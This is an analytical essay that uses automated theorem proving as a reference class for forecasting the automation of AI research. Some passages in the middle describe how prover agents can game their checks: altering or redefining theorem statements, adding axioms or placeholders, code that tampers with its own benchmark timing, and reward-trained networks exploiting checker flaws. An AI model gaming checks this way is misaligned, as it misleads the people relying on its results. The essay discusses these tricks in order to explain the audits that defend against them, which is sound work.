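# Automated theorem proving as a reference class for automating AI research

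## Why theorem proving is used to forecast the automation of AI research

Automated theorem proving, the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements, is one of the oldest branches of artificial intelligence. It became one of the most discussed in the autumn of 2026. In November, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that AI had helped solve hundreds of long-open problems since September, including the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The news set off an argument about automating AI research itself. If AI systems could do the work of the people who design and train them, each generation could help build a better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many expect it would make AI progress much faster.

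Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, argued that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was harder than what nearly every other field demands, and that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research (post quoted in Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, made the narrower claim that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that making AI better is one of the things people can test (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The newsletter Understanding AI took the alarm seriously but gave equal room to the opposite view, that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann Hypothesis may not reach far beyond abstract domains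 such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

### Reference classes

According to Zvi, 35 days before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and guessed that it would be solved in 2050. Forecasters who distrust this kind of expert intuition often use a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes help them predict the outcome of a new one.

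*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method in three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, broad enough to yield statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new project, works out how often each outcome occurred in that class, and then places the new project within the distribution. Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Team members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, their curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The team's first estimate was an inside view, based on the details of their own project, while the expert's recollection gave an outside view, based only on the outcomes of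 similar projects.

Theorem proving is a thin reference class by this standard because it is a single case, or one of a handful if chess and Go count, which is too few for a meaningful distribution. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose when precedents are scarce, as when unfamiliar technologies are introduced. Any event also belongs to many classes, and people who agree on the facts can reach different forecasts by choosing different ones. Wang puts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the hardest intellectual tasks, so once it is automated, everything easier should follow. Yudkowsky puts it among tasks with a definite test. Someone who puts it among exercises in pure abstraction can predict very little from it about research that depends on messy experiments. Theorem proving therefore supports something closer to an argument by analogy, which holds only to the extent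 that the cause of the success in mathematics is also present in AI research.

### Proofs, models and the work of AI researchers

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and symbols for other mathematicians to read. A formal proof is written in code, with every step spelled out according to fixed rules, so that software can check it. This software is called a proof assistant, and most AI provers use one called Lean. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, compares the check to clicking a "verify" button. A person or a program still has to find the proof.

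The programs that now find proofs are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes this stage as imitation, because it pushes the model toward patterns in text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning adds practice, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, when the reward comes from a check, which is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an answer without a human judge.

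Toner explains that developers value automatic grading because it lets them train a model on as many attempts as their computing power allows. If people must grade every attempt, the company can only use as many attempts as it can pay graders for, and hard problems need specialized graders. Automatic checks also help after training, since a model can attempt a problem many times and submit an attempt that passes. She also warns against confusing problems whose answers are easy to check with problems that have a definite answer. Whether a given reaction pathway yields a given chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes real experiments. A request for a poem has no single correct answer, but a program can easily check whether a poem meets a set of formal constraints.

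AI researchers usually start from an idea, such as a change to a network's design or to its training data. They write the code, train a small model with the change, and measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen. A few promising changes go into a frontier run, which trains one of a company's largest and most expensive models. Researchers then test what that model can do. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* sorts researchers' descriptions of their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

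### Three premises

The step from theorems to AI research needs three premises:

1. Automated proving advanced because software could check attempts cheaply.
2. Enough of AI research admits checks of the same kind.
3. What models learn where checks exist either makes up for the rest of the work or carries over to it.

Many people who build AI systems think that progress in mathematics came from how easy it is to check results. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that models do best where they can practice, meaning they can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Marblestone explains the mechanism by comparing a proof checker in mathematics to a chess engine that identifies a losing move, a kind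 of check that a chatbot's open-ended answers lack. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) uses the difficulty of checking to explain why some parts of mathematics and computation move fast while open-ended theory does not.

Wei's evidence only weakly supports his law, however. He observes that AI has solved most of its benchmarks, or standard tests, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that a test without the qualities that make verification easy would struggle to become popular, so his sample would be mostly easy-to-verify tests whether or not his law is true. Better evidence would come from looking for cases that would disprove the link between easy verification and AI progress. One would be a prover that reached the same level without ever training against automatic checks. Another would be a field where checks are equally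 easy but models made no headway despite comparable effort. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a partial example of the first, a research agent called Aletheia that writes, criticizes and revises its mathematics in ordinary language and has produced publishable results. It is not a clean counterexample, because its language model may owe its skill to earlier practice on checkable problems.

Whether AI research has enough checkable tasks depends on how large a speedup is in question. If these tasks take up a fraction *p* of a project's time, and automation makes them instant while everything else takes as long as before, the project runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is five times as fast for *p* = 0.8 and twenty times for *p* = 0.95. Epoch AI's interviews suggest that *p* may be high, since hypotheses and planning, though vital, seem to take relatively little of a project's time, and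 all the participants expected engineering tasks to be the main driver of automation. But the formula doesn't account for the quality of the work, and a bad hypothesis can waste all the engineering that follows from it. Experiments also take machine time that faster coding does not remove.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list many research tasks that already have an automatic score, such as training a small model faster or improving the tools that an agent uses. They find no such score for choosing candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognizing that an approach has failed. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks, partly to guard against "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The premise would be false if companies automated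 the checkable tasks and AI progress hardly accelerated, or if improvements that score well on checks that take little compute regularly disappeared in the large models that people use.

AI systems may not need to do the unverifiable parts of research the way people do. An agent that can run ten thousand small experiments has less need for a researcher's hunch about which ten to run, and Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble current human research. Otherwise, skills learned on verifiable tasks have to transfer to unverifiable ones. Toner saw some early signs of such transfer. Adding code to the training text had improved models on reasoning problems that involved no code, and models trained on mathematics and coding had picked up general habits, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking. But she adds that nobody can predict how well performance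 on one task will generalize to another. Outside verifiable tasks, Karpathy expects progress to come from generalization, "fingers crossed", or from imitation, which he considers weaker.

Wang's argument relies most on this carry-over, yet he grants that in other fields models needed domain knowledge, context and know-how before they became useful, and that raw intelligence was not the bottleneck. If so, a feat of raw intelligence gives little reason to expect the missing know-how soon. Kirgis and colleagues tested something similar by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is evidence against easy transfer, although it comes from only two projects, the reviewers knew that AI had written the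 papers, and the main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which predates the Riemann proof. The premise of carry-over would be wrong if several generations of models kept improving on checkable tasks while experts' grades for their open-ended research stayed flat.

### Six properties of a check

A proof checker and a training run both return a verdict without a human judge, but they differ in six properties that matter to the analogy. *Exactness* is freedom from wrong verdicts, which are either false acceptances (passing a wrong answer) or false rejections (failing a right one). Barring a bug in the checker, an exact check never accepts a wrong answer to the question as stated. *Cost* is the money and computing needed for one verdict, and *speed* is how soon it arrives. *Noise* is how much the verdict varies across repeated checks of the same answer. *Coverage* is the share of what people want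 that the check tests, and the specification gap is the rest. *Resistance to exploitation* is how hard it is to score well by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task.

The closest published precedent is Wei's list of five properties: agreement on what counts as a good solution, speed of checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. Wei defines low noise as a tight correlation between the verdict and the quality of the solution, which combines random and systematic error. The two need to be treated separately, because repeating the check averages out random error but doesn't reduce systematic error. AI research does better than theorem proving on the last property, because a training run returns a number that reflects small improvements, while a finished proof only passes or fails.

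The Riemann proof shows how much an exact check can leave uncovered. Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained, but it cannot confirm that this claim is the famous problem. People had to check the statement too, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified both statement and proof. Some mathematicians wanted more than verification. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, who objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer that question. The formal check was fast. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*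 (2026), two independent checkers accepted the 17 million lines, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. Mint adds that the groups ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not exploit them.

The table compares Lean with four tests of AI research. One is a benchmark that checks the output of GPU kernels and times them. GPU kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. The grades are rough judgments based on how each test works. "Good" always means favorable, so "good" under cost means a low cost.

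| Test | Exactness | Cost | Speed | Noise | Coverage | Resistance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good | The verdict is exact for the stated theorem, but people must confirm the statement and may want an explanation too. |
| GPU kernel benchmark | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Tests try only some inputs, timings vary, and the code under test may interfere with its own measurement. |
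| Small training run | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | The score is a real measurement, but it shifts with random starting conditions and describes only a small model. |
| Frontier training run | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | It tests the model that people will use, at a price that makes repeat runs impractical. |
| Research paper | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Reviewers can ask whether a finding matters, but they disagree and do not verify every line. |

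The table includes the research paper even though peer review relies on human judges and so is not a check in the strict sense. Peer review is the usual way to judge open-ended work, but it is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Peer review is also easy to game, because a developer can submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances.

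A proof checker applies the same rules to a student's exercise and to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so a system that practices on easy problems is already working under the test it will face on hard ones. AI research lacks this advantage because a small training run is only a proxy for a large one. Researchers can't tell from a small run whether an improvement will still hold on a much larger model, a problem known as scale transfer.

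## How a proof assistant checks proofs and how provers learn from it

Lean can apply the same test to the proof of every theorem, easy or hard, because it sorts values into types, as programming languages do. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value, or "term", of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof much as a compiler checks a program, by working out whether the term's type matches the statement.

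### A short proof, state by state

Mathematicians rarely write these terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that build a term piece by piece. After each tactic Lean displays the proof state, a list of the goals that remain open and the hypotheses available for each. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, introduce the idea with the statement that *a* − *b* = *a* whenever *b* = 0. Two tactics are enough to prove it:

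```
theorem sub_of_eq_zero (a b : Nat) (h : b = 0) : a - b = a := by
  subst h
  exact Nat.sub_zero a
```

The first line declares two natural numbers and a hypothesis *h*, which is a term that proves *b* = 0. The goal comes next, and `by` marks the start of the tactics.

| Tactic just applied | Available | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Numbers *a* and *b*; *h*: *b* = 0 | *a* − *b* = *a* |
| `subst h` | Number *a* | *a* − 0 = *a* |
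| `exact Nat.sub_zero a` | | None left |

The first tactic uses *h* to replace *b* with 0 everywhere, so *b* and *h* disappear from the state. The second closes the goal with a complete term, the library theorem that *n* − 0 = *n*, applied to *a*. Together they build a single term for the whole theorem, a function that takes *a*, *b* and a proof of *b* = 0 and returns a proof of *a* − *b* = *a*.

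Some tactics leave several goals. Kripner and Straka's other example is the theorem that *n* × *m* = 0 exactly when *n* or *m* is 0. Splitting *n* and *m* into two cases each (the number is zero, or it is one more than another number) leaves four goals, and the proof has to close all four. A prover can usually work on such goals separately, unless they share a value that hasn't been chosen yet. For example, if a tactic reduces 2 ≤ 5 to "2 ≤ ?" and "? ≤ 5", the prover must use the same number in both goals.

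A tactic can be any program. It may run a long search, call a neural network or contain a bug, and the theorem is no less trustworthy, because a small program called the proof checker examines the finished term from scratch. (Lean users call it the kernel, which is unrelated to GPU kernels.) *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to the LCF proof assistants that researchers at Stanford and Edinburgh built in the 1970s. The protection disappears if software bypasses the proof checker. An older interface for running tactics one at a time did this, and Kripner and Straka's prover found 12 false proofs that it accepted.

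### Checks around the proof checker

The proof checker does not compare a theorem with the problem that was set, so an agent that can edit files might change the statement, redefine a term in it, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes tools to guard against this. One compares the submitted statement with a frozen copy of the original, and another looks for redefined names. For example, `IsGreatest` normally means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set exceeds it. If an agent redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a theorem that uses it looks the same but is much easier to prove.

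A third tool lists every axiom that the proof depends on. Lwin's strict policy allows only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. This audit also catches `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) uses nearly the same rule, counting a problem as solved only if the file builds cleanly, the statement is unchanged and the audit finds nothing beyond those three axioms. Anthropic's model Opus 5 solved all of a set of 100 software-verification tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 under Lwin's policy. Existing lemmas in the software projects can themselves rest on unfinished proofs, so the difference does not show that the model cheated on eleven tasks.

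Lwin exports some proofs to nanoda, a separately written proof checker. This guards against bugs in Lean's own checker, because a false proof would have to pass both. As with the Riemann proof, people still have to confirm that the original statement is the right one.

Proof assistants check proofs fast enough for provers to use them constantly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) limited Lean to 15 seconds per attempt in its training experiments, so a single process could check at least 5,760 attempts a day. Lwin's agents compiled their work a median of seven times, and at most 56 times, before submitting a proof that passed. Checking for problems that the formal rules don't catch costs more. Lwin had a second AI agent review each proof for weakened statements and circular constructions, which accounted for $1.20 of the average $4.72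 spent per problem.

Whether Lean accepts a proof also depends on the version of Lean and its library. In Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, a reader reported getting an error when he pasted one of AlphaProof's published proofs into a newer version of Lean. Another user explained that one of the tactics had since changed. The theorem was still true even though the script that built its proof no longer ran.

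### AlphaProof

Neural provers had been learning from Lean for several years before they reached olympiad level. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) combined a neural network with a tree search and trained the network on the proofs the search found. The paper concluded that existing collections of formal statements would probably be too small in the long run, and that provers would need a way to generate new theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), gets its formal statements from autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

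The translator is a version of Google's Gemini model. According to *AI for Mathematics*, it turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because the team generated several distinct translations of each problem. Many translations were bound to be wrong, but the prover can often still practice on them. For example, if the translator drops a condition and the statement becomes false, the prover can practice by disproving it.

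The prover is a network with 3 billion parameters, small for a language model. It trained on 300 billion tokens of text, then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalized in Lean. Given a proof state, it proposes six tactics at a time and estimates the state's value. In NanoProof, which follows AlphaProof's method, the value is the negative of the depth of the remaining proof, so a state two steps from the end scores higher than one ten steps away.

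A tree search then puts the proposals to the test. It runs each proposed tactic in Lean, discards those that fail, and adds a branch for each one that works. To choose where to look next, AlphaProof adapts the search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero scores each option *a* in a state *s* as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

and follows the highest score. *Q* is the average value found beneath the option so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried the option, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The second term shrinks as the search returns to the same option, which gives neglected ones a turn. Theorem proving needs some changes to this scheme. When a tactic splits a goal into several, all of them need proofs, so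 the search goes first to the one that looks hardest. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the reason, which is that the longest branch determines when the whole proof is complete. A prover also has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move and can keep a single search running until it finds a proof.

A scheduler called the matchmaker decides what to practice on, and it favors statements that the system proves only some of the time. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, half of the attempts aim to disprove the statement instead of proving it. A new statement gets a budget of 250 search steps, and each failure raises the budget by 17 percent, until it reaches the limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. The matchmaker draws statements according to their weights. After the first eight attempts, a statement that the system proves only some of the time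 keeps a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.1 if the system has neither proved nor disproved the statement, and to 0.001 if it proves the statement every time. Disproved statements are removed from the draw.

Each successful proof adds new pairs of states and tactics to a store of up to 60 million pairs. The network trains on samples from this store, with human-written proofs making up a tenth of the training data. The trained network searches better and proves harder statements, and those proofs provide harder training data.

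For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof repeats this process on millions of generated variants of a single problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The network may be able to prove a special case when it can't yet prove the original, and that proof is more relevant to the original than any in the general collection. The variants have no written solutions, so the only reward comes from checking the network's attempts in Lean.

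The supplement gives success rates on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one TPU, a Google chip for AI.

| Budget per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
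| 50 TPU-days | With test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | With test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

These figures do not isolate the benefit of test-time training, since the budget rises a hundredfold in the same step. They do show that more compute keeps improving the results, though the last row uses 360,000 times as much as the first. The combinatorics column shows that AlphaProof needed more than a good check. Lean checks a combinatorics proof as exactly as one in number theory, and with as little compute, yet AlphaProof solved only a fifth of the combinatorics problems with its largest budget. Perhaps combinatorics is harder to express in Lean, or Mathlib has fewer useful lemmas for it.

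Kripner and Straka report that AlphaProof used more computing to translate its practice problems (100,000 TPU-days) than for its main reinforcement learning (80,000). Their own prover took about 97,000 ready-made translations from a public dataset and used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computing. It proved 50.8 percent of the test problems in MiniF2F, an older and easier benchmark, but it cannot yet handle typical olympiad problems. The method therefore works on modest hardware, but nobody has shown that it reaches AlphaProof's level on such hardware.

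In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, on that year's IMO. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

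People also translated the six problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked contestants to find something, such as all functions with a given property, and then prove that it was right. For these, a third system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of candidate answers and guessed correctly on all four, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the thread that Wieser opened. AlphaProof then failed to prove the answer to one of the four, a combinatorics problem.

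### Provers after AlphaProof

AlphaProof checks each tactic with Lean, whereas many provers of 2025 wrote a whole proof before checking it. Writing whole proofs let developers use ordinary language models with little adaptation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to break a theorem into subgoals, with a large model writing an outline in Lean and a smaller one proving each subgoal. Goedel-Prover-V2 added self-correction, using Lean's error messages to rewrite its proof. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proves lemmas first and uses those that Lean accepts to prove the main theorem.

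Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1 percent of MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and that Seed-Prover solved 99.6 percent. PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, showed much larger differences between the designs. The first five rows below come from a January 2026 leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The other rows come from work published in October 2026 by Lwin and by Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (*h1*).

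| System | Solved, of 672 | Budget or cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | 329 | "Medium" setting |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days of an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | 598 | About $1.08 on average |
| GPT-5.5 in h1 | 670 | Less than Aleph Prover |
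| Opus 5 in FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 672 | $4.72 on average |

The last two scores are hard to reconcile. Moalla and colleagues say that only 670 of the problems are solvable, while Lwin, whose company built the system, reports accepted proofs of all 672 from a single run. They may have used different versions of the benchmark. Either way, PutnamBench is now nearly useless for comparing strong systems. Its problems also come from past competitions, so models may have seen informal solutions in training.

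#### Rewards for single steps

Rewarding a prover only for whole proofs wastes information, because a proof with one bad line earns the same reward as gibberish. Kim and Yun used Lean to reward individual tactics. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. The method raised one prover's success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 56.7 to 59.2 percent with 64 attempts per problem, but on the ProofNet benchmark the same prover went from 19.1 to 19.0 percent. One likely reason the gain is small and uneven is that Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. A prover can rearrange an equation correctly for a hundred lines without getting any closer to the theorem. AlphaProof's value network estimates progress, but its estimates can be wrong.

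#### General agents that call Lean

In 2026, general-purpose language models took over most of the work, running as agents that can edit files, run Lean, read the errors and try again. *LEAP* (2026) compares models with and without this feedback on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Without feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Goedel-Prover-V2 model each made up to 128 proof attempts per problem, and neither solved any. Among the agents, Hilbert solved four, Aristotle solved nine, and LEAP and two others solved all twelve. Lean could only reject the finished attempts of the first two models, but its error messages guided the agents to complete proofs as they worked. The agents differed in other ways too, including how they divided up the problems, so feedback may not account for the whole gap.

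Some agents run on models with no special training as provers. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) solved all twelve problems using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with tools for Lean and for consulting other models. It took 3,889 minutes in total, 2,040 of them on a single problem. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten of the twelve in Rocq, a proof assistant that has received far less attention from language model developers than Lean has. The skill evidently does not depend on practice in one formal language. Other developers combine special training with tool use. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to call tools during a proof, and it solved eleven of the twelve, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

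AlphaProof has become a tool for such agents. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a DeepMind system in which Gemini agents evolve a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps in them, and call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. Moalla and colleagues question whether such a complex system is necessary. Their system, h1, is a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, every edit returns errors and open goals, and a validator compares the finished proof with the original statement. If the validator rejects the proof, a model summarizes what went wrong and work continues until the budget is spent. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one long h1 attempt did better than the full DeepMind system at lower cost, with both systems using the same language model.

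Five problems are a small sample, and other evidence on search is mixed. Yao compared a plain agent with a tree search over several agents on 423 verified programming tasks. The tree search solved more of the medium-difficulty tasks and used fewer tokens, but the plain agent did better on the hardest ones, where uninterrupted work helped most. With GPT-5.4 and up to 50 model calls per task, the plain agent already solved 95 percent of the tasks.

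The design of a simple loop can also affect which model does better. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 Putnam problems in an earlier loop, but did better in h1, with the same budget for both models. Moalla and colleagues attribute the change to more efficient use of tools and stored context. A benchmark score therefore depends on how the model is connected to the checker as well as on the model itself.

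As of October 30, 2026, h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, with one run per problem. It also solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams, and 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a similar set spanning more subjects. On a random sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, it proved 78, while AlphaProof proved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, also proved 50 in the same loop, with an estimated cost limit of under 30 cents per problem.

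Some of the skill of these general models, like the one inside Aletheia, may come from earlier training on checkable problems. But a developer no longer has to build a separate prover to benefit from the proof checker.

### Where the check has to be exact

Most of the judgments inside a prover are inexact. AlphaProof's translator makes mistakes, its value estimates are guesses, and its matchmaker follows a rule of thumb. These errors waste computing time but don't put false theorems into the output. *Aristotle* (2025), a prover that also learns from its own successful searches, relies on inexact judgments too. One of its models judges and corrects the formal statements Aristotle trains on, and another predicts whether a formal proof follows the informal one. Developers in other fields could build these parts even if their only check were a language model's opinion.

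The check on each step during a search can also be imperfect, as long as a stricter check follows. Kripner and Straka search for proofs through a fast interface and then verify every finished proof directly in Lean. Checks that determine rewards need to be more reliable. Occasional random false acceptances would only add some bad pairs to AlphaProof's training data. A flaw that the network could exploit repeatedly would do more damage, because reinforcement learning trains the network to repeat whatever passes the check.

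An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare a proof with, so people can believe a finished proof without reading it only if it has passed an exact check. h1's longest accepted proof was 7,124 lines long, and one of its successful attempts took 95 hours of work.

Exact checking also matters when a system builds on its own results. Suppose that each accepted lemma has a probability *ε* of being false, independently of the others. The probability that a proof using *n* lemmas relies only on true ones is then (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which is only 37 percent for 100 lemmas with a 1 percent error rate. Seed-Prover can build on many of its own lemmas because Lean keeps *ε* close to zero. The same calculation applies to an AI system that combines a hundred changes to a training recipe, each accepted after a noisy experiment, but errors there usually do less harm. One false lemma can invalidate a whole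 proof, whereas a useless change to a recipe typically removes only part of the expected gain.

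## What automated mathematics has achieved, from 1956 to 2026

Exact proof checking is much older than the provers that now learn from it. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program, to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that would yield it in one step and treating whatever was still missing as a new problem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Checking a step was easy, since a rule of logic either applies to a formula or doesn't, but choosing one was hard because the number of possible proofs multiplies with every line.

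In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The logician Hao Wang soon had a program that proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes of computing, but those theorems belonged to propositional logic, where a mechanical procedure can settle every statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no such procedure exists for the richer logic that ordinary mathematics needs. When a program has searched for a proof in that logic for a week without success, there is no general way to tell whether it is close to one or none exists.

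Proof assistants for ordinary mathematics followed within a decade. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began one called Automath in 1967. By 1977, nearly fifty years before AlphaProof, his student L. S. van Benthem Jutting had translated a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis into it, showing that software could check real mathematics.

### What the slow decades show

A program finally produced something like the theorem that Simon and Newell had in mind in October 1996, 28 years after their deadline. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and mathematicians know several short lists of laws from which all its other laws follow. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether it is enough that "or" (∨) ignores order and grouping and that, with "not" written ¬,

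¬(¬(*x* ∨ *y*) ∨ ¬(*x* ∨ ¬*y*)) = *x*.

In 1996, EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra, after a search of about eight days. The problem suited the program unusually well because it involved a handful of equations and needed no library of earlier results. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and it is debatable whether this one, apart from being late, was important enough to count.

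On more typical mathematics, provers improved steadily but slowly. Mizar is a proof assistant with a library of tens of thousands of formalized theorems. *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2013) reported that automated provers, using machine learning to select useful earlier theorems, could prove about 40 percent of the library. Ten years later, *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* reported about 60 percent, a gain of about two percentage points a year. People had already proved these theorems and arranged them in a convenient order.

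Meanwhile, mathematicians used proof assistants mainly to confirm results they had found themselves. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, publicly backed an effort to check one of his theorems in Lean because he thought it might be his most important and was not entirely sure of it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Johan Commelin and other volunteers confirmed the part that worried him in about half a year.

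An exact check that takes little compute is therefore not enough for fast progress. Provers also needed a way to guess which steps were promising, which large neural networks supplied. So the fact that AI research has automatic scores does not by itself show that it will soon be automated. But the long wait in mathematics is a poor guide to how long automating AI research will take, because researchers already have the language models that earlier work on theorem proving lacked.

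### From olympiad problems to open ones

AlphaProof, which won silver in 2024, checked every step with Lean. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the olympiad's six problems, enough for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit, and people graded them. Olympiad mathematics evidently did not require formal checking during the search, though Aristotle reached the same level that summer with proofs in Lean.

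In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet released. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted judged six of its agent Aletheia's answers correct, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI first expected six of its own answers to be correct, then lowered the number to five. Because these answers were not formal proofs, only specialists could determine whether they were correct.

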